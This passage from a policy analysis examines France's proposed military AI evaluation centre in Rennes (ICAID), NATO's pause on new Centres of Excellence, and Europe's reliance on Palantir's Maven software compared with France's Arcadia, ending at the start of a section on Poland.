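The review may be the one that NATO's catalogue describes. The policy on Centres of Excellence dates from September 2020. In 2025 the Military Committee had it revised, partly to merge it with the document that lists the criteria for accreditation and reassessment. When the catalogue appeared, the allies had not fully agreed on the new version, which remained a draft "until further notice". This review began before the first reports about Rennes, so if it stopped the French project, France was unlucky in its timing and was not the target.

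But nobody has publicly connected the two, and the catalogue does not mention a pause. It describes accrediting new centres as part of the Norfolk staff's normal work, and says the staff had drawn up a list of subjects for possible future ones. The old criteria also stay in force until the allies approve the new text. The revision alone would therefore not have required NATO to stop accepting offers, so somebody must have decided to stop, or at least declined to let new offers through.

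It is unclear who decided on the freeze. Le Monde Informatique attributed it to the alliance, which suggests a collective decision. Under the consensus rule, France would then have had to accept it, or at least not object. An informal halt would need only one ally, which could keep an offer off the agenda by withholding its agreement. The freeze was still in force on 13 November, and no end to it has been announced since.

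### American resistance

Only La Lettre appears to have reported American resistance to the Rennes project, and its summary gives no reasons for it. The United States does not seem to have explained its position publicly. The word "early" suggests that the resistance had weakened by October, so the United States may not have caused the pause.

American policy on NATO in general is easier to document. In February 2026 Elbridge Colby, the US under secretary of war for policy, called for a "NATO 3.0" that would concentrate on deterring Russia, with Europeans taking responsibility for their own defence while the United States focused on China. Steptoe (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Britain and Italy are to take over two of the alliance's joint force commands from American officers. By this logic, the United States should welcome an AI centre that Europeans staff and pay for.

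According to Steptoe, the United States also wants to keep steering the alliance and to prevent a European-led defence body from duplicating its work or discriminating against it. A French-led centre that writes the tests for military AI could look like such a body, particularly if American products did badly in the tests. This is a guess about American motives. A simpler possibility is that the United States objects to spending effort on any new centre while it is leaving old ones.

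The United States' conduct in 2026 fits the simpler guess. It has given up its role as framework nation of the centre for naval operations in Norfolk, which will formally close in late 2027, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. It has also left the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, which it helped to found. The Helsinki centre said the withdrawal followed a presidential memorandum of 7 January that covered a number of international organisations. That centre is not on NATO's list of accredited centres, so the American withdrawals are not limited to accredited bodies.

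### The case for fewer centres

There were reasonable arguments in 2026 for NATO to stop adding centres. It already had thirty, each with its own director, steering committee and annual programme. Some work on closely related subjects: one covers maritime security, another naval mine warfare and a third operations in confined and shallow waters. In his foreword to the 2026 catalogue, Admiral Vandier of Allied Command Transformation asked the centres to share their products and research "to avoid duplication and maximize efficiency". He was addressing existing centres, but the same concern applies to a thirty-first.

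A new centre costs NATO almost nothing directly, but it needs officers and civilian experts, and the countries that would send them to Rennes are already short of people who understand both AI and military operations. The Norfolk command also has to assign each centre a specialist, coordinate its programme and inspect it.

The American withdrawals make this shortage worse. According to Steptoe, the United States is reportedly declining to refill up to 200 of its 400 posts in NATO bodies, including Centres of Excellence, as they fall vacant. The number is small compared with the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe, but some current and former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the effect on the alliance could be disproportionate. If Europeans have to fill even half of those 200 posts, they will need about three times as many people as ICAID's entire minimum staff. A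 Polish personnel planner could reasonably ask why Poland should send officers to Rennes before the vacant American posts elsewhere are filled.

La Lettre also reported in October that NATO was reducing the number of its centres and that the one in Utrecht for command and control, or how commanders plan, direct and coordinate operations, was set to close. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Orchestrating Transformation* (2025) called it the only accredited organisation devoted solely to command and control.

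The report needs some caution because no second source seems to have confirmed it. NATO C2COE's *Conference 2026 Proceedings Published* shows that the Utrecht centre held a three-day conference in Rotterdam in 2026 and then published the proceedings. NATO's list marks the Norfolk centre as closing but not the Utrecht one, although that note refers to mid-2026 as still in the future, so it may predate the decision. Utrecht does look vulnerable, because its only sponsors are the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United States (NATO C2COE, 2026), and if the Americans left, the other two would have to support it alone.

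Supporters of Rennes could use the Utrecht centre's closure to argue their case. Systems that combine battlefield data and propose courses of action belong to command and control as much as to AI, and NATO would have fewer people studying them once Utrecht had closed. But NATO might find it awkward to accredit a new centre on a closely related subject just after closing one with years of experience in the field. It would first have to explain why it hadn't given the AI work to Utrecht.

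### Where ICAID could duplicate NATO's work

NATO has no Centre of Excellence for AI, but several of its bodies already work on the subject.

| NATO body | What it does | Where ICAID could overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board | Turns NATO's principles for responsible AI into practical guidance; began work on a certification standard in 2023 | Common reference standards |
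| DIANA, the accelerator for defence start-ups | Gives companies grants and access to a network of test centres | Methods for testing new products |
| Science and Technology Organization | Runs research groups of scientists from allied countries | Research on evaluation |
| Communications and Information Agency | Buys and runs NATO's own software, including Palantir's Maven | Advice on purchase and deployment |
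| Allied Command Transformation | Organises experiments and coordinates the centres' work on doctrine and lessons learned | Exchange of experience, monitoring of new technology |

The overlap is greatest in evaluation, which France emphasises most. NATO's revised 2024 AI strategy already calls for an alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI, which would use DIANA's test centres. The Review Board's certification standard also seems much like the *référentiels* that ICAID's staff would write.

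The two efforts could fit together. A certification standard sets out what a developer has to show, for example that someone has tested the system for its intended use, but it can leave open the details of the test, such as how to count a half-hidden launcher. The Review Board brings together national representatives who have other jobs, whereas ICAID's staff could work on such details full time. Demand for that work should also rise. According to NATO, allied leaders at the 2025 summit in The Hague endorsed a plan to speed up the alliance's adoption of new technology considerably. Faster purchases leave each army less time to devise its own tests.

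Some existing centres would make better customers for ICAID than rivals. The air operations centre near Lyon has built ALEXO, a planning tool for air-to-air refuelling that replaces manual work with automated decision support. The cold weather centre has opened a site for testing uncrewed systems and autonomous sensors in sub-zero terrain. Both need a reliable way to measure how often their tools fail, and neither specialises in AI testing. The cold weather site could in turn give ICAID access to snowy terrain, which detectors trained on summer fields need most.

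Duplication becomes a serious objection if ICAID moves beyond methods. If it ran its own AI courses for staff officers, bought test ranges or advised NATO commands on particular products, it would soon compete with one of the bodies in the table. But NATO requires an accredited centre to show expertise in four areas: concepts and experiments, doctrine and standards, education and training, and lessons learned. What France has published about ICAID barely mentions training. To qualify for accreditation, the centre may have to add work that overlaps more with what others already do.

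### France's reply

France responds to the pause by arguing that armies are adopting AI now and that recognition can follow. The first claim is hard to dispute. ICDS argues that European allies need to accelerate the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI, and each army that buys a system in the meantime will choose its own way of testing it. These methods are hard to change because test data, contracts and training depend on them. A common method introduced in 2030 would have to replace five or more national ones, while a rough version in 2028 might arrive before most of them exist.

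It was also unclear how long France would have had to wait. The revised policy had already spent months as a draft, and the allies could take another year to agree on it. France would then have had to get its offer accepted before it could negotiate the memoranda. Instead, it can settle the founding texts with its partners in the meantime, and a NATO centre would require much of that work anyway. The agreement that the participating countries plan to formalise in March 2027 covers roughly the same subjects as NATO's operational memorandum. If the drafters followed the NATO model from the start, they would have less to renegotiate later.

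The second half of the reply is plausible but less certain. NATO's procedure allows for centres that already have premises, so an early opening doesn't disqualify ICAID. The choice of members could be a bigger obstacle. France has invited "like-minded nations", while an accredited centre must open its activities to every ally, including any the founders would rather exclude. Countries outside NATO can join an accredited centre only as contributing partners, without a vote on the steering committee. If ICAID gave a non-NATO founding member a full vote in 2027, it might have to take that vote away to gain accreditation.

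Waiting could also hurt France's case for accreditation. The assessors will check whether ICAID duplicates something NATO already has, and if the alliance builds up its own testing scheme during the pause, they could conclude in 2029 that it does. The allies will have good reason to recognise the centre, however, if five armies are using its methods by then and NATO's scheme has made little progress.

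France cannot promise its partners accreditation, because all 32 allies must agree, any one of them could refuse, and the American position is unknown. The ministries in Berlin, Rome, Warsaw and Stockholm would do well to decide in March what ICAID is worth to them if NATO never recognises it.

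## How far Europe can do without American military software

While the Rennes project waited for NATO's approval, the alliance was installing AI software from the American company Palantir in its headquarters. The software, called the Maven Smart System, puts battlefield data from many sources on one screen and helps commanders decide what to do. France is developing a rival called Arcadia, and Germany and the Netherlands also want a European alternative. Hardly anyone involved disputes that Palantir's product is ahead today, but there is disagreement about how risky it is to rely on it and how much Europe should pay to end that reliance.

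### From a drone's camera to a commander's screen

Maven began as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. According to Defence Matters, it now combines drone footage, satellite pictures, sensor readings and intelligence reports, searches them for patterns and marks possible targets.

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher on a road near a forest. A ground radar has been tracking a convoy on the same road, and an intercepted message mentions fuel for the unit. Each report reaches headquarters in its own format and over its own network. The software first converts the reports to a common format and records the time and place of each one and who may read it. Image recognition programs then go through the video and mark the launcher.

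Next, the software has to recognise that the shape in the video, the moving dot on the radar and the unit in the message may be the same vehicle. Palantir does this with what it calls an ontology, a model of the things an army cares about, such as units, vehicles and bridges, and how they relate. The launcher gets one entry with all the evidence attached. A staff officer sees one symbol on her map instead of three, and can click on it to check the video. If she thinks the launcher is a valid target, she sends the entry to whoever can approve a strike, along with a list of the guns and aircraft within reach. Later images update the entry, so the next shift knows whether the launcher is still there.

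The recognition programs are the easiest part to replace. NATO's Maven Smart System works with models from different companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It is much harder to copy the system's connections to drones, radars and national networks, and to keep them working whenever a data format changes.

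### Who uses Maven in Europe

NATO bought the system in 2025 and began training staff on it that August. On 22 June 2026 it reached what the alliance calls "full technical operational capability", meaning it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. NATO still had to install it more widely across the subordinate headquarters.

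NATO built more than 50 applications into Maven during 2025, according to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Some have little to do with targeting. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes how exercise planners use Maven to write scenarios together. In one exercise in 2026, the software automated the imaginary enemy's moves.

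NATO's purchase doesn't oblige any member to buy Maven for its own army. A spokesman for the alliance's military headquarters said that nations are free to choose their systems (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). But a country can depend on Maven without a licence. Germany already uses analyses that NATO and some member states produce with it, according to Digital Today. Any European officer in a NATO headquarters will probably work with it too.

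Ukraine, which is not a NATO member, has used Maven widely against Russia, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The Dutch armed forces use some Palantir software, but the report doesn't specify which products.

### What dependence means in practice

The most obvious risk, that Washington turns the software off, looks smaller than it sounds for NATO's version. Rozouvan reported that Arnel David, the American colonel who directs the alliance's Maven task force, described the system as "NATO sovereign-owned with NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centres". The contract isn't public, but unless the licence includes a technical lock, nobody in the United States could simply switch the system off.

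Ending support would do damage more slowly. Suppose the American government ordered Palantir to stop helping NATO. The map would still work the next day. A few weeks later, an ally might change the format of its drone feed, and the feed would disappear until someone at NATO worked out how to reconnect it. After some months, engineers might find a security hole that only Palantir could close, and NATO's security board would have to decide whether to keep the system on the classified network. A headquarters might keep going like this for half a year, but it would struggle, particularly in a war.

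Services that a supplier runs on its own computers are far more exposed. In June 2026 Washington cut off non-American users' access to Fable, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, according to *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026), an AFP report in Arab News. Users who reached the model over the internet had no copy of their own to keep running. Satellite links have a similar weakness. Ukraine reported in November that further disruptions to its SpaceX service had affected the entire front line. Whatever the cause, the Ukrainian army could not repair the network itself because it belonged to SpaceX.

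Germany's main problem is who has access to the data. In April 2026, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber service, ruled out Palantir for a planned cloud and AI project. He called it "unthinkable" at present to give industry personnel access to national German datasets, according to Grosswald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project*. He objected that outside staff, particularly people linked to Palantir, help to operate Maven, but did not complain about technical performance.

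American law makes access more important. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a court order can oblige a company subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data are stored abroad. Palantir has little to hand over if only NATO can access the servers, but if the company's engineers can log in as administrators, a lawyer could argue that the data are partly under its control. Whether "NATO data on NATO servers" are protected from such an order therefore also depends on who can log in.

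The cost of dependence is hard to estimate because NATO did not disclose what it paid for Maven. A supplier's bargaining position usually improves after the first contract, because the customer keeps building on the product. If rewriting each of NATO's 50 applications for another system took four engineers six months, the work would total 100 engineer-years. NATO would also have to retrain staff and pay for both systems during the changeover. Palantir can therefore charge quite a lot at the next renewal before switching makes financial sense.

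### The case for leaving

France's chief of defence staff expects control of data to be central to sovereignty and thinks France cannot leave it to either China or the United States, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). This political argument has become stronger as the Trump administration has reduced the American military presence in Europe. European armies are being asked to do more by themselves, but they would depend on software whose support another government could restrict.

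France has also acted on it, at least in intelligence work. On 16 June 2026 Sébastien Lecornu, by then prime minister, announced that the domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, had decided to end its contract with Palantir and move to the French company ChapsVision. The headline of TRT World's *French spy agency ends Palantir contract in push for digital sovereignty* suggests that the contract had already ended, which Palantir denied. Both Lecornu and Palantir can be right, because the agency can decide to leave before the contract ends. The agency had renewed the contract only six months earlier, according to TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. It will presumably need both products while it moves its files and retrains its analysts.

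Lecornu's announcement came a week after the Fable cut-off. The timing may have helped him make the case in public, but the DGSI could hardly have chosen a replacement for its main analysis software in a week. The renewal half a year earlier suggests that the agency had doubted the alternative for some time, or at least wanted a fallback.

Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, chose ChapsVision over Palantir in May. According to *Germany chooses EU analytics company over US-based Palantir* (Biggs, 2026), it will use the company's ArgonOS platform, which connects an agency's own records with open sources and runs locally. Reports differ on whether the BfV was already a Palantir customer. Either way, two of Europe's larger security services now think a European product is good enough for their work.

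An intelligence analyst following a suspected spy may take weeks to connect a phone number, a bank account and a flight booking, but a military command system has to update thousands of positions while the enemy jams its links, and its users have minutes. The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) reports that ChapsVision executives argue they can match Palantir's capabilities and leave clients in control. The two intelligence contracts support that claim for intelligence work but are weak evidence that the company could replace Maven.

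### What Paris and Berlin agreed in July

On 17 July 2026, Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz met at Nörvenich air base in western Germany and agreed that France and Germany "will examine the development of a European sovereign digital backbone" (Franco-German Defence and Security Council, 2026). TNW reported this as a pledge to build a European rival to Palantir's military software, but the agreed text commits the two countries only to examining the idea. They are to take into account French and German products for AI, cloud computing and data security. The text gives Arcadia as one example and adds "comparable German solutions" without naming any.

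The two governments have promised to study a common system, not to build one, and they name Arcadia only as an example. Their agreement on combat aircraft and drones was evidently firmer, since the same document says that France and Germany "will define" a common standard for these to work together.

In September, Politico reported on internal German government notes it had obtained, which TNW summarises in *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. The officials who wrote them worried that Arcadia's data and technology came exclusively from French defence companies, and that Germany would exchange dependence on an American supplier for dependence on French ones. They wrote that work with Arcadia "must not undermine" Germany's efforts to build its own platform, but accepted that Germany would have to share information with the French system so that the two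 could work together.

This objection is reasonable, though slightly weaker than the list of suppliers in the notes suggests. One of the four supposedly French companies is Airbus, in which the German state owns about as many shares as the French state. France has also opened the programme to more companies. But a German general would still have reason to ask who could change the software if France and Germany fell out over, for example, a crisis in Africa. The answer would depend much more on the contract than on where Airbus has its head office.

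### Arcadia

Arcadia is the French forces' planned command platform. Like Maven, it uses AI to combine battlefield data into one picture. It builds on Artemis, an earlier armed forces ministry project for processing very large amounts of data. The army has worked on Arcadia with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. By June 2026, it had used the platform in the exercises Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France. That month, General Patrick Justel, the army's deputy chief of staff, described Arcadia to reporters as "our response to Maven".

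The procurement agency has not yet chosen suppliers for much of the platform. It plans to use several and to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026, its deputy head, Alexandre Lahousse, told Reuters. Thales built a prototype in five months and intends to bid on every layer, against competition from ChapsVision and the Danish company Systematic, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). Five months is fast for a prototype, which suggests that the basic screens and functions are not the hard part of such a system, and Maven's lead comes from years of connecting it to real armies.

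Lahousse expects forces to be able to deploy a version of Arcadia in the field by mid-2027. Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, does not expect it to enter service before the end of 2027. The two dates may refer to different stages, with a few units using an early version in the summer before it enters general service. If so, the French army will have its first usable version at about the time ICAID opens.

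Arcadia's funding is less clear than its timetable. La Lettre described it as a multi-billion-euro programme, while the French government promised roughly €2 billion for all defence AI between 2024 and 2030. Both figures can be right only if Arcadia also draws on other budgets, such as those for networks and command systems, or if much of the spending comes after 2030. France therefore has good reason to look for partners to share the cost.

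The European Commission had set aside €3.3 million in grants for Arcadia, according to the German notes, but then concluded that it did not qualify as a European Defence Project of Common Interest. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported that the project seemed too typically French, "for the time being", even though the shortlisted bidders include around ten manufacturers from several countries. France protested, and it can apply again when the project is more mature. The grant would have paid for very little of the programme, so France's main loss was a European label that would have made Arcadia easier for other governments to buy.

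Justel nevertheless described allied interest as strong. According to him, European partners say they chose Maven "because there's no choice" and would take a European system if one existed. Such comments may just be officers being polite about a colleague's project, and Justel did not name any country that had ordered it.

### What the June trial could measure

France entered Arcadia in CWIX, the yearly NATO exercise in Poland where engineers connect their countries' systems. The 2026 exercise was due to run from 8 to 26 June. The choice of CWIX followed from Justel's main technical criticism of Maven, which was that it had not integrated Federated Mission Networking, NATO's rules for joining national networks in an operation. France had built Arcadia to comply with those rules.

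Palantir replied that Maven was "compliant with the principles" of those rules and that it was working with NATO towards certification. Neither compliance with principles nor a design goal amounts to certification. The company also pointed to two NATO data-security standards that Maven already met, which govern the labels showing who may read a file. A system can handle such labels correctly and still fail to exchange a map overlay with a French brigade, so Justel and Palantir each had a valid point.

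In an exercise like CWIX, engineers connect pairs of systems and check whether one can send a particular kind of data and the other can receive and use it. The useful result is a list of which exchanges worked and which failed. It might show, for example, that one Polish system received French unit positions correctly while another lost the time stamps. France could use such a list to support or correct its claim that allies can connect to Arcadia easily.

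Even a perfect list would leave the comparison with Maven mostly open. It would not show how many launchers Arcadia missed, how often it put the same launcher on the map twice, or whether a staff using Arcadia made better decisions than one using Maven, or the same decisions faster. To find that out, somebody would have to give both staffs the same data and the same problem and compare the results.

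### The case for staying with Palantir

The simplest argument for Maven is that it exists and works. A NATO commander said in the summer of 2026 that there was no real European alternative, TNW reported. General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands NATO's operations, told Reuters that he had "yet to find anything" that could combine and interpret such diverse data as flexibly. He is American and his headquarters is a Palantir customer, but some European officials also told Reuters that Europe has nothing with Palantir's scale, deployment and operational experience.

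That experience is hard to get any other way. The Pentagon has adopted Maven as its core military software and used it in the 2026 war with Iran. Every week of such use reveals faults that no exercise would, such as a data feed that fails when 3,000 people open it at once. Arcadia's engineers can learn a lot from the Orion 26 exercise, but it is too short and controlled to replace sustained use in a war.

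People who want to leave Palantir make similar concessions. Germany hopes to deploy its own data platform from 2027 and has shortlisted the German firms Almato and Orcrist and France's ChapsVision. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that none of them would match Palantir's capabilities, but that they would be "good enough", keep German data under German control, and meet about 80% of the army's needs within a year.

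The Reuters source did not specify what the missing 20% is, so it is unclear whether 80% is enough. Germany is getting a good deal if it lacks only convenient features that most staffs rarely use. But if connecting a new type of drone would take months instead of days, the missing 20% could matter more than the rest in a war, when equipment changes constantly.

Another objection is cost. France, Germany and Britain are each developing a platform, according to Justel. The Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years, probably from a combination of Dutch and other suppliers. Each country will pay separately to connect many of the same radars and drones, obtain security clearance and train its staff. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister for arms procurement, told Reuters that Europe has a lot of knowledge in AI and decision-making, but that it is "very fragmented, and that is the problem".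 Europe is also short of air defence and ammunition, and money spent on a fourth platform for the same purpose is not available for them.

In late November, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, accused those responsible for European innovation policy of either lacking competence or avoiding difficult decisions, according to *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026). Karp has a commercial interest in the matter, and insulting customers is unlikely to persuade them that they can safely depend on his company. Still, if a government rejects Maven in 2026 and receives a working replacement in 2029, its commanders will have worse information for three years, which is also a military risk.

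The arguments for staying with Maven are strongest for NATO's own headquarters, which have just finished the main technical work and share the system with American officers anyway. They are weaker for national armies that haven't yet bought anything, because those countries can choose a European system and connect it to NATO's. Palantir told Ruitenberg that it would welcome integration with Arcadia "or any other national system".

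### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Technological sovereignty means that a state can use, change and keep running a technology without permission from another state or a foreign company. No European army can do all three with every layer of an AI system, from the processors to the screen. These armies depend on foreign permission more for some layers than for others.

| Layer | What Europe has in late 2026 | If American suppliers stopped |
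|---|---|---|
| Chips | No equal to Nvidia's processors for training large models | Installed machines keep running, but armies cannot expand or replace them |
| Cloud and data centres | Its own sites and operators, often with American equipment | Little happens at first on an isolated site; a service run from outside may stop at once |
| Models | Mistral's models, which are usable but behind the best American ones | Online models stop at once; models on an army's own computers keep working |
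| Applications | Products for intelligence work; command systems still in development or testing | The software slowly gets worse, and replacing it takes years |

France's Asgard supercomputer, which AMIAD uses for classified work, illustrates the bottom layer. The American company Hewlett-Packard designed it and Nvidia supplied the processors, according to RSIS. The French company Orange manages the software, and France fully controls the machine's operation. The ministry passed over the French computer maker Atos when it awarded the contract in 2024, but an Atos machine would almost certainly have needed American processors too.

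France's reliance on Nvidia processors only partly undermines its claim to sovereignty. Nvidia cannot take back a processor that is already in a guarded building near Paris, and a model that AMIAD trains on it will still work if relations with Washington collapse. France will depend on American suppliers again when parts break or when the ministry wants a machine ten times as powerful. It would have years to respond to an embargo on chips, whereas it would have no time if it relied on an online model and lost access. But without new chips, it could not keep up with other countries' AI for long.

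The ministry acknowledges the problem. According to RSIS, it wants strict data security for now when it works with foreign companies, and in the longer run a European industry that makes its own advanced hardware. Building that industry is beyond any defence ministry's budget. A single American regulation can also change a small country's access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped Poland's purchases of advanced AI chips while largely exempting France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

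The cloud layer is easier to bring under European control because it consists mostly of buildings, staff and contracts. NATO already keeps Maven's data in its own data centres. Airbus has begun moving critical applications from Amazon's cloud to a French one, TNW reported. Both arrangements still need foreign hardware, but a European operator can decide who enters the building and who has the administrator's password. That control would address much of Daum's objection.

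Europe depends heavily on one company, Mistral, for large language models. DW has described it as the only European company that can build them. This overlooks some smaller developers, but no other European company has a comparable role in defence. In January 2026 the French ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its forces and services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it does not show how much the forces will use the models. The French army has also developed a language model for staff officers, Berthier, named after Napoleon's chief of staff.

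This independence leaves France with somewhat weaker models, since the strongest are American. The difference may hardly matter for translating a report or drafting an order, but it would matter more for an AI agent that has to plan a supply operation over many steps. NATO's Maven can run a Mistral model, so an army can also depend on America for the application and on France for the model, or the other way round.

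Governments argue most about the application layer, perhaps because they can change it most easily. A German army using Arcadia would be safer from decisions in Washington but would gain little sovereignty if only French engineers could alter the code. It would gain much more sovereignty from any supplier, even a foreign one, that provided the source code, the right to modify it and documentation good enough for German engineers to use. Few suppliers like to sell on those terms, and the buyer also needs its own engineers to modify the code.

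### What ICAID could change

ICAID's staff will write methods, so the centre will not supply Europe with command systems or chips. But it could help governments find out what they gain and lose by leaving Palantir, which they now learn mostly from generals, suppliers and unnamed officials.

ICAID could start by testing the German figure of 80%. It could give staffs using Maven, Arcadia and the German platform the same exercise, with identical video, radar tracks and messages. Observers would count how many real launchers reached the commander's map and how many appeared twice, and measure how long it took to add a drone feed new to the system. A ministry could then see which 20% was missing and decide whether it needs it.

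The centre could also measure dependence directly. For two weeks, a headquarters would run its system without any of the supplier's staff, remote support or updates. Its own technicians would have to repair two or three faults that the organisers planted. At the end, they would try to move all the data to a competitor's product. A minister would learn more about sovereignty from the number of days the system kept working and the share of the data that survived the move than from the supplier's nationality.

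The *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), from the German digital ministry (BMDS), includes a plan for a common way to assess Europe's critical digital dependencies, but it expressly excludes defence and national security. ICAID's partners could write a military equivalent if their governments allow it.

ICAID's methods will come too late for the first purchases. France wants to award the first Arcadia contracts before the end of 2026 and Germany wants to deploy its platform from 2027, but ICAID is not due to open until summer 2027. Its methods could still influence upgrades and later buyers, such as the Netherlands, which has set itself a deadline of about late 2028.

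A bigger difficulty is that France's AMIAD is involved in Arcadia and is also the driving force behind ICAID. If the centre's first comparison found that Arcadia was nearly as good as Maven, German officials would wonder whether France had chosen an exercise that favoured Arcadia. France could reduce the suspicion by leaving the scoring to officers from countries with no competing product, and by agreeing in advance to circulate the results whatever they were.

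Testing Maven would require NATO's cooperation and probably Palantir's. Palantir's willingness to connect Maven to Arcadia does not mean it would agree to a published comparison, and software licences sometimes forbid customers to publish performance tests. ICAID could draft a standard clause that gives buyers the right to publish them. Governments would have to insist on the clause before signing, because a supplier has little reason to agree to it afterwards.

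## What Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden stand to gain

France announced the four declarations of intent, but little is known about why the four governments made them. The dpa-AFX report on onvista and Anadolu Agency's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026) both rely on the French ministry's statement and quote no minister from Berlin, Rome, Warsaw or Stockholm. The statement says "France and its partners" share the general aim of faster AI readiness, but gives no separate reason for any country. The motives below are therefore inferences from what each country builds and buys.

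The four countries start from different positions. Germany has turned Palantir down for now, while Poland signed a contract with the company a week after the Rennes conference. Italy's government is the largest shareholder in its main defence supplier, and Sweden has let an AI program fly a fighter jet.

### Germany

Germany has the most options still open. In September 2026 its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, were evaluating 30 AI tools to speed up battlefield decisions, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026), a Reuters report. Vice Admiral Daum, who had ruled out Maven in April, expected a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full implementation in 2028. Most of the tools came from German companies. One of the few foreign competitors was France's ChapsVision, which had also been on the shortlist of three in the spring.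 Either Germany widened that search or the 30 tools belong to a larger project.

Another candidate, Ukraine's battle management system DELTA, appeared the day before the Rennes conference began. Germany wants to develop it further with the Ukrainians and test it in the Bundeswehr, according to *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026), from the German defence news site hartpunkt. Unlike Arcadia or any purely German product, DELTA has been used against Russia for years. But it was developed around Ukrainian drones and networks, and it might need a lot of work before a German division could rely on it.

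The best-known German company in the field is Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021. On 11 November it presented Clarity, a platform of AI agents for recognising and assigning targets (hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026)). A week earlier, Helsing had given the procurement office the source code of its mission software for combat aircraft (hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026)). If the code came with the right to modify it, German engineers could maintain the software without Helsing.

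Germany is also changing how it buys arms. For some months the Bundeswehr has been introducing a modular, open architecture in its arms projects, according to hartpunkt's *MOSA* (2026). This means building systems from parts with defined interfaces, so that an army can replace the image recognition, for example, without replacing the whole command system. This reduces dependence on any one supplier but creates more work for testers, because each new part can fail alone or in combination with the others.

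Germany still buys from other American suppliers despite turning down Palantir. It has ordered 35 F-35 fighters, and in 2025 BWI, the Bundeswehr's state-owned IT company, chose Google to supply an isolated cloud. BWI is also due to spend about €50 million on an AI tool that collects and analyses public information from the internet (hartpunkt's *Internet Reconnaissance* (2026)).

Even Germany's refusal of Palantir may not last. Palantir replied that customers can install and run its software without company staff on site, according to osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir*. If German inspectors could confirm this, Daum would lose his main objection. He told Handelsblatt that the Bundeswehr was interested in the software's functions, and he limited his refusal to "at the moment", according to Reuters' *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (2026).

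ICAID could give Germany a fair way to compare all these products, which it would need just as much if it chose a European supplier. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the civil rights organisation GFF, welcomed the domestic intelligence service's reported refusal of Palantir, but she told DW that such tools are "black boxes" whoever makes them. She was talking about civil liberties, but a battalion commander also can't see how such a tool produced a target list.

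ICAID will open too late to help with the prototype, but Germany will have perhaps a year between the prototype and full use to apply a common testing method. The Bundeswehr could do this testing without ICAID, and it already planned to test the products on its spring shortlist. It probably needs the centre's methods less than the smaller partners do and has more interest in shaping those methods. German officials worry about replacing dependence on America with dependence on France, and they would find it easier to object to a French-inspired test while it was still a draft.

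### Italy

Italy depends heavily on one company, Leonardo, which makes radars, helicopters, drones and military electronics. The Italian treasury owns about 30% of Leonardo, which runs its own supercomputer, davinci-1, in Genoa. In November 2025 the company presented Michelangelo Dome, a planned defence system that would use AI to combine data from land, sea, air and space sensors, predict attacks and coordinate the response.

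The arrangement gives Italy a domestic supplier with long experience of sensors, but makes independent evaluation difficult because the state earns dividends from Leonardo, buys its products and promotes them abroad. If an Italian officer found that a Leonardo detector missed too many missile launchers, the result would be unwelcome in several ministries. A method written with four other countries would give her some protection, because she could show that she had followed the same steps as a tester in Sweden.

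ICAID could also help Leonardo's sales. The company exports widely, and each foreign customer may want its own proof that an AI product works. Leonardo would save time and money if it could give them all one test report that they already knew how to read. This seems a plausible reason for Italy to join, although its government may not have seen it this way. The risk is that a bad result would reach foreign customers just as easily, along with competitors such as Thales.

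Italy's Leonardo and France's Thales jointly own two space companies, Thales Alenia Space and Telespazio, and Leonardo holds a quarter of the missile maker MBDA. But Italy is building its next fighter with Britain and Japan rather than joining the Franco-German project. ICAID would give Italian officers a regular place in French and German discussions of military AI, which the fighter programme does not.

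Italy has close ties to American industry. It plans to buy 115 F-35s, and Leonardo runs an assembly line for them at Cameri in Piedmont. Italian and Norwegian specialists share a laboratory at an air base in Florida, where they prepare the data that their F-35s use to recognise threats. Leonardo also controls Leonardo DRS, an American company that sells to the Pentagon. Rome therefore has little reason to support a centre that Washington regards as a campaign against American suppliers, and it has an interest in keeping the centre's work technical.

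Relying on Leonardo also leaves Italy with gaps. The company is strongest in sensors and the equipment that carries them, and Italy has no developer of language models comparable to Mistral. If the Italian army wanted to use a French or American model for staff work, ICAID could advise it on how to test the model. That might be more useful to Italy than any of the centre's work on radar or drones, where Leonardo already employs hundreds of specialists.

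### Poland

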